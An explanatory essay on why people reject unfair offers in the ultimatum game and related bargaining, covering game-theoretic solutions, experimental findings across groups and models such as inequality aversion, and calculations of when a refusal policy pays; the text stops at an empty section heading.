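# Rejecting unfair offers at a cost to oneself, in the ultimatum game and other bargaining

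## The ultimatum game and why refusing looks irrational

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game in which one player, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, each gets the share the proposer named, but if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Economists have run the game as an experiment since the early 1980s, and *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Zamir, 2000) describes it as probably the most studied and debated game after the Prisoner's Dilemma.

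A responder who turns down a low offer loses money immediately and gets nothing visible in return. Yet if everyone expects her to turn down low offers, she may never receive one. Anyone who bargains therefore has to decide whether to adopt a rule of refusing unfair offers, and whether to follow it when refusing leaves them worse off.

Suppose the sum is $10 and offers come in whole dollars. The players are strangers and play once. They cannot discuss the offer, and the responder cannot make a counteroffer. Both know all of this. If the proposer offers $3 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $7 and the responder gets $3. If the responder refuses, the $10 goes back to the experimenter.

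### The same structure in a used-car sale

Few real negotiations consist of a single offer from a stranger, but many have the same structure as the ultimatum game. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of a used car. The only seller in town values her car at $5,000, and the only buyer values it at $8,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $3,000 of gain to divide, but they gain nothing if they cannot agree on a price. If the buyer offers $5,300 and convinces the seller that he will go no higher, she must choose between $300 of the gain and nothing, like a responder offered $1 out of $10.

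The car sale differs from the laboratory game because the buyer and seller might go through several rounds of offers, and other people might hear about the deal. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison fits even better when a union bargains with a company it can shut down, because neither side has a market of competing offers to turn to.

The disagreement point is what each side gets if there is no deal. In the laboratory it is zero for both. In the car sale, the seller would keep a car worth $5,000 to her and the buyer would keep his money, so neither would gain anything and the disagreement point, measured in gains, is again zero for both. A better alternative raises it. If a dealer in the next town would pay the seller $5,400, she has reason to turn down $5,300 even if she doesn't care about fairness. A refusal is puzzling only when the offer is better for the responder than the disagreement point.

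The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither side can gain unless the other loses. On a graph of the proposer's dollars against the responder's, it is the straight line from $10 and $0 to $0 and $10. Every accepted offer lies on that line, whether the split is even or $9 to $1, so efficiency is no guide to how the money should be divided. CORE Econ's textbook unit *The ultimatum game* accordingly describes the outcome in which the responder accepts the smallest possible offer as Pareto efficient, although unfair. A refusal wastes the money and leaves both players with nothing, which is off the frontier because another outcome would have been better for both.

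### Working backwards from the last move

Backward induction is the standard way to solve a game in which the players move in turn. One starts with the last decision, works out what that player would choose, and takes that choice as given when working out the move before. In the ultimatum game, the responder decides last. If she is offered $1, accepting leaves her a dollar richer and refusing leaves her with nothing, so she accepts if she cares only about money. The same is true of any larger offer. The proposer knows that she will take any positive offer, so he picks the one that leaves him the most, offering $1 and keeping $9.

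A responder offered $0 gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses, so self-interest doesn't settle her choice. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, solve a version with 100 units to divide and find two solutions. Either the responder accepts every offer and the proposer offers nothing, or she refuses only an offer of nothing and he offers one unit. The difference matters little here, so this section uses the $1 offer for simplicity.

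The argument needs two assumptions: the responder wants only money, and the proposer knows it. If either fails, so does the prediction.

### Why the threat to refuse is not credible

A strategy in game theory is a complete plan, so the responder's strategy includes a response to every possible offer, even those the proposer never makes. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only his or her own strategy. The $1 outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but so is one in which the proposer offers $5 and the responder plans to refuse anything less and accept anything else. If he offered less, he would get nothing, and if he offered more, he would keep less than $5. She can't do better either, because he is offering $5 and no other plan would get her more. Her plan to refuse low offers loses her no money, because he never makes one.

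An offer of $5 is only one of the possible equilibrium outcomes. Zamir notes that any division can be one, with the proposer offering some amount and the responder planning to refuse anything less. For example, it is also an equilibrium for the proposer to offer $9 and the responder to plan to refuse anything under $9. Apt and Simon list an equilibrium in which the proposer offers nothing, the responder would refuse every offer, and both get nothing. Nash equilibrium alone is therefore little help in predicting how the players will divide the money.

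It helps to cut the game down to two possible offers, $5 and $1. The table gives the proposer's money first. (It leaves out the perverse plan of accepting $1 and refusing $5.)

| | Accept both offers | Accept $5, refuse $1 | Refuse both offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer $5** | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |
| **Offer $1** | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

*Ultimatum game* (2023), a paper on the role of regret in the game, finds two Nash equilibria in a reduced version where the proposer can make either a low or a high offer. In one, the proposer makes the low offer and the responder would accept either. In the other, the proposer makes the high offer and the responder would accept only that.

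The order of moves distinguishes the two equilibria. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some decision onward, and each offer starts one that contains only the responder's choice. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The plan of accepting $5 and refusing $1 does not meet this condition, because after an offer of $1 the responder would be choosing $0 over $1. Of the two equilibria, only the $1 one is subgame perfect.

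The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 and gave it its present name in 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He wanted to exclude equilibria that prescribe bad choices at points in the game that play never reaches. He also observed that a table like the one above does not show whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect, because it leaves out who moves when.

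Game theorists usually describe the problem in terms of threats. A threat is credible if the other side has good reason to expect the player who makes it to follow through. "I will refuse anything under $5" is a threat to the proposer, but it isn't credible if he knows that the responder wants only money. He can offer $1 and expect her to accept. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) study a close relative of the game in *Credible Threats*. One player can leave the split at $7 for himself and $13 for the other, or he can grab $17 and leave $3. If he grabs, the other player can accept the $3 or punish him by reducing both payoffs to zero. When both players care only about money, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for the first to grab and the second to accept.

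### Judging the act and judging the policy

Whether refusing is a good idea depends on when one asks. Once the proposer has offered $1, the responder can no longer get $5. He can only choose between $1 and nothing, so refusing, judged as a single act, loses him $1.

Before any offer arrives, the responder chooses a refusal policy, which is a fixed rule for which offers she will refuse and how often. Suppose the proposer learns her policy, believes it, and then makes the offer that earns him the most. She gets $1 if she accepts any offer and $5 if she refuses everything under $5, so the policy of refusing earns her $4 more.

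The puzzle is that a policy of refusing low offers can earn a responder more, even though each refusal loses money. When the policy works perfectly, she never has to refuse, but it works only because she would. If a proposer offers her $1 anyway, she must either give up the dollar or reveal that she was bluffing. The policy's success also depends heavily on the proposer believing her. Against someone who offers $1 no matter what, she ends up with nothing, while a responder who accepts any offer gets $1.

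In a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the game theorist Robert Aumann compares this with an old division in ethics. Utilitarians disagree over whether to judge each act by its consequences or to judge the general rule behind it, and Aumann thinks self-interested choice can be read in the same two ways. His example is a student who turns down 20 marks out of 100 from a stranger. The act is a plain loss, but it follows the rule "don't let people kick you in the stomach", which is a good rule most of the time. In his view, people follow such rules because learning and evolution gave them the rules, along with the pride and sense of insult that enforce them. Aumann would still advise the student to take the 20 marks, though he might not manage it himself.

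So for Aumann the anonymous, one-time game is a case where a good rule misfires. *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) gives the general version: rules of thumb usually work well and may work poorly in contrived situations, because evolution works on the common case. Yudkowsky disagrees about the one-time game itself. If the proposer worked out how the responder would answer before he chose his offer, then her way of answering has already affected what he offers, and she can take that into account even after she has seen it. (Under causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects from now on are best, she should take the dollar all the same.)

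Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where the proposer can tell what sort of responder he faces. A proposer matched with an anonymous stranger has to guess from how people in general behave. One responder's willingness to refuse low offers then does very little to raise the offer she receives, even if widespread willingness to refuse raises offers for everyone.

### Three accounts of why someone might refuse

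People do refuse low offers, and one explanation is that they value fairness itself. CORE Econ has a simple model of this for a sum of $100. The responder thinks an even split is the norm, and when an offer *y* falls short of $50 she gets satisfaction worth *R*(50 − *y*) from rejecting it, where *R* measures how much she minds. She refuses when that satisfaction exceeds the money:

*y* < *R*(50 − *y*), which rearranges to *y* < 50*R* / (1 + *R*).

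With *R* = 1 she refuses anything below $25, and with *R* = 4 anything below $40. With *R* = 0 she accepts every positive offer. When *R* is positive, refusing a low enough offer is her best reply even after the offer is made, so her threat to refuse is credible and consistent with subgame perfection. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) similarly shows that as players give more weight to such motives, the lowest offers and refusal thresholds that an equilibrium can sustain go up.

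Anger can have a similar effect. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' model, a player who expected $13 and then sees the other player grab $17 is frustrated, and may prefer wiping out both payoffs to taking her $3. If she expected the grab, she is not frustrated and takes the money.

Someone might also refuse an offer to protect a reputation. If the seller lets her car go for $5,300, the next person she bargains with may hear of it. By refusing, she gives up $300 today in exchange for better offers later. This can make sense even for someone who cares only about money, but only if she will bargain again and others can find out what she did. Aumann gives a related account of pride, which he takes to be a mechanism that protects reputation and operates even when nobody is watching.

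On the third account, the responder follows a policy of refusing low offers because it gets her a better offer in this game, even though there are no later rounds and she has no taste for fairness. The policy helps her only because the proposer expects her to follow it.

In ordinary bargaining, these motives all lead a responder to refuse low offers, so distinguishing them takes an unusual case. Suppose the experimenter forbids the proposer to offer more than $2. A responder who dislikes unequal outcomes still has just as much reason to refuse $2. But if she refuses in order to shape offers, she no longer has a reason to, because no policy could have got her a higher offer. And a responder who is angry at people for breaking a norm might not punish this proposer, since he had no choice.

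### What "irrational" means here

Refusing an offer is irrational in the plain sense that it is costly at the moment of choice. Whether it is irrational in some deeper sense is disputed. Swistak (2015), in *Some Problems with Judging Rationality*, examines a version of the game under different assumptions about what the players want, and argues that a gap between equilibrium predictions and actual choices does not by itself show that anyone was irrational, because theorists may have been wrong about the players' preferences. That defense does not cover a responder who wants only money and refuses as a matter of policy, and decision theorists disagree about whether she is irrational.

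Yudkowsky remarks that if refusing $1 is merely a useful fit of irrationality, the person refusing might as easily demand $9 as $5. He would rather find a notion of rational refusal that includes some restraint on what people demand.

Zamir tells of a student in Jerusalem who came up to him after an experiment, upset that he had earned nothing. The student blamed the other players for being so stupid as to reject positive amounts of money. He understood backward induction perfectly well, yet he had the worst result. Zamir replies that perhaps it was rational *not* to play the subgame perfect equilibrium. This seems right for proposers, since their earnings depend on what responders actually do. It does less to justify the choices of the players who turned the student down, because each refusal left the responder with nothing too.

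## What people do when offered an unfair share

Responders in experiments refuse low offers often enough that a proposer who offers the minimum usually earns less than one who offers 30 or 40 percent of the money. The refusal rate varies a lot between groups and with the details of the game. Changing those details is the best way to find out why people refuse.

### The first experiment

In September 1977, Werner Güth, in his first month as a professor at the University of Cologne, received 1,000 German marks from a workshop meant to persuade game theorists to run experiments. In earlier bargaining experiments, people usually talked face to face, so physical attraction or prior acquaintance could affect the deal. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that he wanted to exclude such influences as far as possible and started with the simplest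 bargaining model he knew, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982), Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had 21 proposers each divide a sum of between 4 and 10 marks. Falk gives the results in a set of lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The average offer was 37% of the sum, and seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. When experienced participants played a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of the 21 offers, so those pairs earned nothing.

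That sample is tiny, but later experiments had similar results. According to Güth and Kocher's survey, proposers offer 40–50% on average, and responders almost always accept such offers. The survey also reports that acceptance is close to zero for offers below 20%, but some of the groups described below accept them more often.

Ken Binmore and colleagues soon tested game theory again with a two-round version, in which a responder who refused could make a counteroffer over a sum that had shrunk to a quarter of its original size. They concluded that backward induction predicts behavior reasonably well once people have had a little practice, and that the one-round game is a special exception. Güth and Reinhard Tietz then tried more extreme versions, where the sum shrank to a tenth or to nine tenths of the original. Backward induction predicts that one side will get only a tenth of the original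 sum in either version, but no pair ever agreed to that split.

### How often people accept each offer

In the second of two studies in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015), responders in a $10 game accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers, 27% of $2 offers and 20% of $1 offers. The responders were 306 psychology students at California State University San Marcos. Each answered 20 offers online, four at each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5, supposedly from 20 earlier participants. The researchers paid only a random subset of the students according to their decisions. Yudkowsky's wiki entry, *Ultimatum game*, quotes these acceptance rates but attributes them only to "one paper".

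The table lists these rates alongside those of two groups from a 2006 comparison of societies by Joseph Henrich and colleagues. The figures for those two groups come from CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*

| Share of the sum offered | California students (Calvillo and Burgeno) | US students (CORE Econ) | Kenyan farmers (CORE Econ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% accept | 58% | 2% |
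| 20% | 27% | 65% | 10% |
| 30% | 45% | 85% | 52% |
| 40% | 79% | 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The acceptance rates in the first column are probably too low to represent people in general. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first study, 184 students from the same pool answered a single offer of $2 out of $10, and 54% accepted it, twice the rate for the same offer in the second study. One possible reason is that students in the second study also saw offers of $4 and $5, which may have made $2 look worse. The small payment may also have lowered acceptance, since earlier research found that people refuse hypothetical offers more often than real ones. But that would apply to both studies, so it can't explain the difference between them.

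The two studies tested whether people who think carefully accept more unfair offers. The students also took a test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Students who did well on the test accepted more offers, but the scores explained only about 2% of the variation in acceptance. The gap between high and low scorers was about the same at every offer size. If high scorers were suppressing an urge to punish, one would expect the gap to be widest on the worst offers, so Calvillo and Burgeno concede that the high scorers may simply have understood the game better.

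### What varies between groups and settings

The Kenyan farmers in the table were far less willing to accept low offers than the US students, and proposers in both groups seem to have anticipated how their responders would react. A farmer who offered 40% could expect to keep about 58% of the sum, since 96% of responders would accept. Offering half would have left him 50%, and offering 30% only about 36%, because almost half of responders would refuse. Among the students, the most profitable offer was 30%, which left the proposer about 60% on average. In both groups, the most common offer was also the most profitable. CORE Econ notes that this is consistent with proposers who were purely selfish and judged their responders well, although it doesn't rule out that the farmers also liked sharing.

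Rural Missourians refused low offers even more readily than the Kenyan farmers did, and almost every Missourian proposer offered half, so the table does not show that Kenyans care more about fairness than Americans. In some communities in Papua New Guinea, responders commonly refused offers of more than half. They may have disliked inequality even in their own favor, or not wanted to owe a stranger for a large gift.

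Offers also depend on how people become proposers. In most experiments, the experimenter provides the money and assigns the roles by chance. Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles instead, and the proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's. Hardly anyone then split the money equally, and offers were around a third of the total, roughly in line with what each side had paid. Other experimenters gave the proposer's role to whoever did better on a quiz, which also made equal splits less common. So people seem to expect an equal split when nobody has done anything to deserve more.

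Responders refuse much less often when they compete with each other. In one experiment, the proposer made the same offer to two responders and needed only one of them to accept. Each responder refused less often than in the ordinary game, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% of the sum to 26%. A responder who refuses in this version may not deprive the proposer of his share, because the other responder can still accept the offer and take the money.

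### A formula for disliking inequality

The best-known model of these choices is inequality aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. A person *i* who receives *x*ᵢ while the other player receives *x*ⱼ gets utility

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *α* max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − *β* max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

The first term is the person's own money. The second subtracts an amount for every dollar she is behind, and *α* measures how much she minds being behind. The third subtracts an amount for every dollar she is ahead.

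Take an offer of *y* out of $10, where *y* is less than $5. If the responder accepts, she gets *y* and is behind by 10 − 2*y*, so her utility is *y* − *α*(10 − 2*y*). If she refuses, both players get nothing and her utility is zero. She therefore refuses when

*y* < 10*α* / (1 + 2*α*).

With *α* = 0.5, the threshold is $2.50. An offer of $2 would leave the responder $6 behind the proposer, which lowers her utility by 3 units, more than the 2 she gains from the money, so she refuses. An offer of $3 would leave her $4 behind, which lowers her utility by 2 units, less than the 3 she gains, so she accepts. The threshold stays below $5 however large *α* is.

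The same formula gives the *α* a responder needs to refuse each offer, which is above 1/8 for $1, 1/3 for $2, 3/4 for $3 and 2 for $4. If inequality aversion alone explained refusals, Calvillo and Burgeno's rates would imply a wide, though perhaps not absurd, spread in *α*. A fifth of the students would barely mind getting less than the proposer, while another fifth would mind each dollar of disadvantage more than twice as much as they valued a dollar of their own.

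The formula correctly predicts that people refuse low offers more often than high ones and accept equal splits. It also explains why responders accept less when they compete, since a responder who refuses while her rival accepts gives up her own money and is still behind the proposer. It has more trouble explaining why some people in Papua New Guinea refuse offers of more than half. To refuse $6 out of $10, a responder would need a *β* above 3, meaning that each dollar of being ahead bothers her more than three dollars of income please her.

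### Changing what the proposer could have offered

Inequality aversion depends only on who ends up with what. If the division and the consequences of refusing it stay the same, nothing else about the offer should affect the responder's decision. Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in 2003 with a simplified game in which the proposer chose between just two divisions. One was always $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder (treating the amounts as dollars), and the experimenters varied the other.

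Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and Anger in the Ultimatum Game*, report two of the comparisons. 44% of responders refused $2 when the alternative was an even split, but only 27% refused it when the alternative was $2 for the proposer and $8 for the responder. Proposers behaved as if they expected this: 31% chose the $8/$2 division in the first case and 73% in the second. Yudkowsky cites the same paper for the related result that responders are far more likely to accept $2 when the rules forbid the proposer to offer more.

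The usual explanation is reciprocity, meaning that people punish unkindness and judge it partly by what the other person could have done. Keeping most of the money seems greedier when the proposer could have split it evenly than when the only alternative was to give most of it away. An older experiment by Sally Blount supports this explanation, because responders refused more often when a person had chosen the division than when a random procedure had.

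There is strong evidence that responders care about the proposer's intentions, but not that they are indifferent to outcomes. More than a quarter still refused $2 when the proposer's only alternative was to be very generous, and distaste for the outcome is the obvious explanation for many of those refusals. Yudkowsky goes too far in thinking that the result makes no sense if people have an innate distaste for unfair outcomes.

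The regret paper, also called *Ultimatum game*, offers a more calculating interpretation, in which responders refuse in order to push proposers toward better offers in the long run. On this account, refusing makes sense only if the proposer regrets not making the better offer more than the responder regrets the money she lost. Responders can push a proposer into splitting evenly if he had that option. If the alternative was giving away $8, there is little point in refusing, because they can't realistically push him into that. *Ultimatum game* suggests testing this interpretation against reciprocity by pairing rich responders with poor proposers. If responders are judging intentions, they should refuse no more often than before, since a poor proposer has an even better excuse for not giving most of the money away. If they are applying pressure, the rich ones should refuse more, because they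 can better afford the loss.

### When refusing doesn't hurt the proposer

Another way to separate the motives is to remove the responder's ability to punish. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. If she is offered $2 out of $10, she can accept and end up $6 behind him, or refuse and end up $8 behind with nothing. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts that she will accept, whatever her *α*. A wish to hurt the proposer gives her no reason to refuse either, since refusing doesn't reduce his share.

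Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues ran this game and reported in 2009 that 30–40% of responders still refused unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version where the proposer would never learn of the refusal. Inequality aversion, reciprocity and a desire to send a message can't explain the private refusals. The remaining explanation is something more like self-respect, or an angry reaction made without considering whether it will achieve anything. Yamagishi's group connected this to the idea of emotion as a commitment device. The drop from the ordinary game's refusal rate suggests that a large share of ordinary refusals do depend on the proposer losing money.

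### Raising the stakes

The formula also wrongly implies that the threshold stays the same share of the sum even when the sum is large. For a sum of *S*, the threshold is *S* × *α*/(1 + 2*α*), so someone who turns down $2 out of $10 should also turn down $20,000 out of $100,000.

For a long time, experiments didn't settle whether people reject unfair offers less often when more money is at stake, partly because few proposers make very low offers when the sums are large. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues published an experiment designed to draw out low offers, run in villages in northeast India with sums as high as 20,000 rupees. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject the same percentage of the total, and at the highest stakes the rejection rate approached zero. This is probably the most important limit on the laboratory evidence for someone setting a refusal policy.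 Most of that evidence concerns people giving up a few dollars, and it would be unwise to assume that they would also give up several months' wages.

### Anger and disappointed expectations

Many researchers think that people refuse unfair offers because they are angry. Aina and colleagues tested a precise version of this idea with 352 students at Bocconi University in Milan, who played in pairs. The proposer could either choose a default division that gave the responder a decent sum or make a greedy offer, which the responder could accept or refuse. In the theory they tested, as in Dufwenberg and colleagues' model of anger, frustration equals the gap between what the responder expected to earn and what the greedy offer would give her.

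The experimenters varied when the responder had to decide. Some responders decided after seeing that the proposer had made the greedy offer, while others had to say in advance what they would do if he made it. Frustration should affect only the first group, since nothing has yet disappointed the second. Responders who decided in advance accepted 73% and 79% of the time in the two versions of the game, while those who had seen the offer accepted 51% and 57% of the time. The second pair of figures comes from only 72 decisions, but a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

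Expectations mattered as well. Among responders who decided on the spot, those who refused had put the chance of the default division at 62% on average, compared with 42% for those who accepted. But the gap was similar among those who decided in advance, who weren't supposed to be frustrated. Contrary to another prediction, refusals were no more common when the default division gave the responder €11 than when it gave €8, even though responders had more to be disappointed about. Aina and colleagues suggest that because the €8 default was an even split, passing it up looked like a worse moral offense, which may have cancelled out the smaller disappointment. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

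Other experiments also suggest that anger plays a part. Aina and colleagues cite work in which responders who could send the proposer an angry message refused less often, and Calvillo and Burgeno cite a study in which people accepted more unfair offers after a ten-minute wait. Responders who were drunk or short of sleep refused more often. These results suggest that people refuse on impulse and that calmer thought overrides it. But when researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a part of the brain involved in self-control, people accepted more unfair offers, which would suggest that the impulse is to take the money and that refusing takes effort.

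People who decided in advance which offers to refuse refused less often than people who decided after seeing an offer. This is some evidence against the view that human refusals follow a policy, since deciding in advance is the closest these experiments come to setting one. But proposers did not know these plans, so a tough plan could not have earned a better offer.

### Spite, fairness and morality

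People who refuse unfair offers are often not fair themselves, though we would expect them to be if refusing were a defense of fairness. Calvillo and Burgeno cite a 2012 study by Yamagishi and colleagues, in which refusing unfair offers was unrelated to how people behaved in three other games that test cooperation, trust and generosity.

*Social preferences or moral concerns*, the 2025 paper by Pau Juan-Bartroli and José Ignacio Rivero-Wildemauwe, tries to explain this by adding a moral motive to the Fehr–Schmidt formula. A person with degree of morality *κ* puts weight 1 − *κ* on the money he actually gets and weight *κ* on what he would get if the other player followed the same strategy as he does. He chooses both an offer and a refusal threshold before learning which role he will play. If his threshold is higher than his own offer, two copies of him would never reach a deal, which reduces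 the moral part of his utility.

They find that a person will refuse some positive offers if and only if his *α* is positive. Morality alone never leads to a refusal, but it makes people with a positive *α* more likely to refuse. In a $10 game, a person's threshold is 10*α* / (1 − *κ* + 2*α*), provided that he would himself offer at least that much. With *α* = 0.5, the threshold is $2.50 for someone with no morality in this sense (*κ* = 0) and about $3.33 for someone with *κ* = 0.5, who puts less weight on the money he gives up.

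Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call *α* "spite" and conclude that spite drives refusals. This conclusion is less damning than it sounds, because it depends partly on the name they chose for the parameter. In their setting, disliking being behind and wanting the other player to have less lead to the same refusals, so a responder's refusals can't show which of the two she feels.

Using estimates from another experiment, the paper sorts people into three types and predicts that two of them would refuse low offers. In the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say, one of these two types gives nothing away as dictator and the other gives away a substantial share. They have about the same degree of morality but different social preferences. The predicted thresholds for refusal are lower than those in earlier experiments, and the exercise is meant to be qualitative,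 but it fits earlier findings that both selfish and generous people refuse. A proposer therefore learns little from a refusal about whether the responder would treat him fairly.

### Whether refusing serves the people who do it

No single motive explains all of these results. Inequality aversion explains much of the basic pattern, but not why responders in the two-option games take the proposer's intentions into account. The impunity game requires a motive to refuse even when refusing achieves nothing. Even a complete account of the motives wouldn't show whether refusing is good for the refuser, since anger might make someone richer or poorer.

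Kenyan farmers in the responder's role took home roughly 27% of the sum on average, and US students roughly 16%, as calculated from CORE Econ's figures for offers and acceptances. The farmers refused more but still earned more, because proposers offered them much more. This is what one would expect if refusals led to better offers, but the two groups differ in many ways, so the comparison can't prove it.

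Refusing looks less worthwhile for an individual farmer. If one farmer had accepted every offer while the rest kept refusing, proposers couldn't have told her from the others, so she would have faced the same offers and taken home about 32%. We can therefore learn little from anonymous games about a responder whose policy the proposer can see.

A refusal can come too late to change a greedy offer if the proposer didn't expect it, as also happened with the Milan students. When responders were to decide on the spot, proposers expected about 70% of them to accept a greedy offer in one version and 73% in the other, but the true rates were 51% and 57%. Nearly two thirds of these proposers made the greedy offer, and many of them met a refusal they had thought unlikely.

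## Working out whether a policy of refusing pays

A policy of refusing low offers pays if enough proposers learn of it and raise their offers to cover what the responder loses by refusing low offers from the rest. Outside anonymous experiments, proposers often know something about the responder, and the responder can at least estimate whether they know enough for the policy to pay.

### A test for a single offer

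Suppose a responder refuses anything below a threshold *t*. With probability *v*, the proposer knows her policy and offers exactly *t*, which she accepts. Otherwise he offers a lower amount *b*, which she refuses. On average she earns *v* × *t*. A responder who accepts everything gets *b*, so the policy pays when

*v* × *t* > *b*, which rearranges to *v* > *b* / *t*.

Suppose a responder refuses any offer below $5 from a sum of $10. If proposers who don't know about this policy offer $1, it pays when more than 20% of proposers know about it. If they offer $3, it pays only when more than 60% do. The policy is easiest to justify for a responder who would otherwise get very low offers, because she loses little by refusing them.

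This version of the test slightly favors accepting, because it assumes that a responder who accepts everything gets *b* from every proposer. A proposer who knows she accepts everything would probably offer her less. If he offers some minimum *m*, she earns *v* × *m* + (1 − *v*) × *b* on average, and refusing pays when *v* > *b* / (*t* − *m* + *b*). The table compares the two versions for a threshold of $5.

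| Offer from an uninformed proposer | Refusing pays if *v* exceeds | The same, if informed proposers offer a pushover $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 20% |
| $2 | 40% | 33% |
| $3 | 60% | 43% |
| $4 | 80% | 50% |

*v* is the hard number to estimate. A proposer counts toward it only if he has heard of the policy, believes it and is willing to change his offer. If 60% of proposers have heard of it but only half of those respond by offering $5, then *v* is 30%. That is enough for the policy to pay if the others offer $1, but not if they offer $3. A responder can try to raise *v* by making her policy known, or reduce her losses by refusing low offers only some of the time.

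Offers that already meet the threshold don't affect the test. Suppose half of all proposers would offer a stranger $5 and the other half $1. The policy changes nothing with those who would offer $5, so whether it pays depends only on the others. It again breaks even if 20% of them raise their offers to $5.

A good alternative to the deal makes refusing cheaper. The seller in the used-car example would gain $300 from an offer of $5,300 and $1,500 from an even split at $6,500. With no other buyer, holding out for $6,500 pays if *v* exceeds 20%. If a dealer would give her $5,200, refusing costs her only $100, and the threshold for *v* drops to about 8%.

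### When the same two people bargain again

In a longer relationship, the proposer can learn the policy from the refusals. Let *δ* be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose a single refusal makes the proposer offer *t* from then on. The responder gives up *b* now and gains *t* − *b* in every later round. Since she can expect *δ* / (1 − *δ*) later rounds, refusing pays when *δ* > *b* / *t*. This is the same fraction as before, so if *t* is $5, she needs more than a 20% chance of another round to refuse $1, and more than a 60% chance to refuse $3.

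If a stubborn proposer gives in only after *n* refusals, the condition becomes *δ*ⁿ × *t* > *b*. With a 90% chance of another round each time, it would be worth refusing up to 15 times to raise the offer from $1 to $5, but only up to four times to raise it from $3 to $5.

The responder rarely knows *n* in advance, so she might refuse once and go back to accepting if nothing changes. With *δ* at 90%, this pays if the proposer has more than about a 3% chance of giving in when he is offering $1, or 17% when he is offering $3. These thresholds are low, but a proposer who suspects that she will refuse only once has a strong reason to keep his offer the same and wait for her to accept again.

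A policy of refusing also has a problem when both players know which round is the last. If the responder wants only money, she will accept any offer in that round, because she has no later offers to protect. Refusing in the second-to-last round therefore can't improve the last offer, and by backward induction, refusing in any earlier round can't improve later offers either. The calculations above avoid this problem because there is always some chance of another round.

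How much a refusal achieves also depends on how proposers adjust their offers. *A Reactive-Darwinian Model for the Ultimatum Game* (da Silva, Valverde and Lamb, 2019) models proposers who each make the same offer to four responders and then raise or lower it slightly. The probability that a responder accepts equals the share offered. A greedy proposer, who cuts his offer if at least one responder accepts, ends up offering about 16% of the sum. A moderate one, who cuts only if at least two accept, ends up at 39%, and one who cuts only if all four accept ends up at 84%.

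One person's refusal therefore always affects the cautious proposer, but it affects the greedy one only if the other three refuse too. The responders in this model accept at random and have no policies of their own, so the model cannot show whether an individual gains overall by refusing.

### When accepted deals become known

Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether a habit of refusing would spread through a population. Each player follows a fixed strategy rather than working out the best reply. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because people imitate successful players or because successful players have more offspring.

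*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) begins with a version of the game that allows only two offers, one high and one low, both under half the sum. Unfair players offer the low amount and accept it. Fair players offer the high amount and accept nothing less. Soft players offer the high amount but would accept the low one.

If players know nothing about each other, the unfair strategy eventually takes over. In a population of fair and soft players, everyone makes high offers, so nobody has to refuse an offer and the two strategies earn the same. The number of soft players can then grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, anyone who makes low offers does well.

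If proposers who normally make high offers sometimes find out that a responder is soft and offer her a little less, soft players earn less than fair players even when nobody else makes low offers. Soft players then no longer replace fair ones, however small the average reduction is. The unfair strategy can still persist if it is common enough to begin with. For example, if the high offer is 40% of the sum and soft players get 30% on average, then in a population of only fair and unfair players, the unfair ones take over only if they start at more than 70%.

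Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any refusal threshold, each playing about 50 times per generation in each role. A fraction of the players learned of each accepted offer. A proposer offered his usual amount or the lowest amount he knew the responder had accepted, whichever was less, and occasionally tried something slightly lower. When no one learned of accepted offers, offers and thresholds fell almost to zero. As the fraction who learned of each one increased, both rose toward half the sum, even though the same two players might never meet again.

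This is close to the visibility test, but here proposers learn how a responder behaves from the responder's reputation. If a responder accepts $1, later proposers may offer them $1 too, and refusing avoids that risk.

Both the result from Nowak and colleagues and the visibility test can justify refusing, but neither shows that the threshold should be a fair one. Nowak and colleagues assume that nobody demands more as a responder than he would keep as a proposer. Without that restriction, and with perfect information about thresholds, proposers end up offering almost everything. In the visibility test, raising the threshold from $5 to $9 lowers the required *v* from 20% to 11% when the low offer is $1, provided that informed proposers still make the higher offer.

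### Giving in too soon

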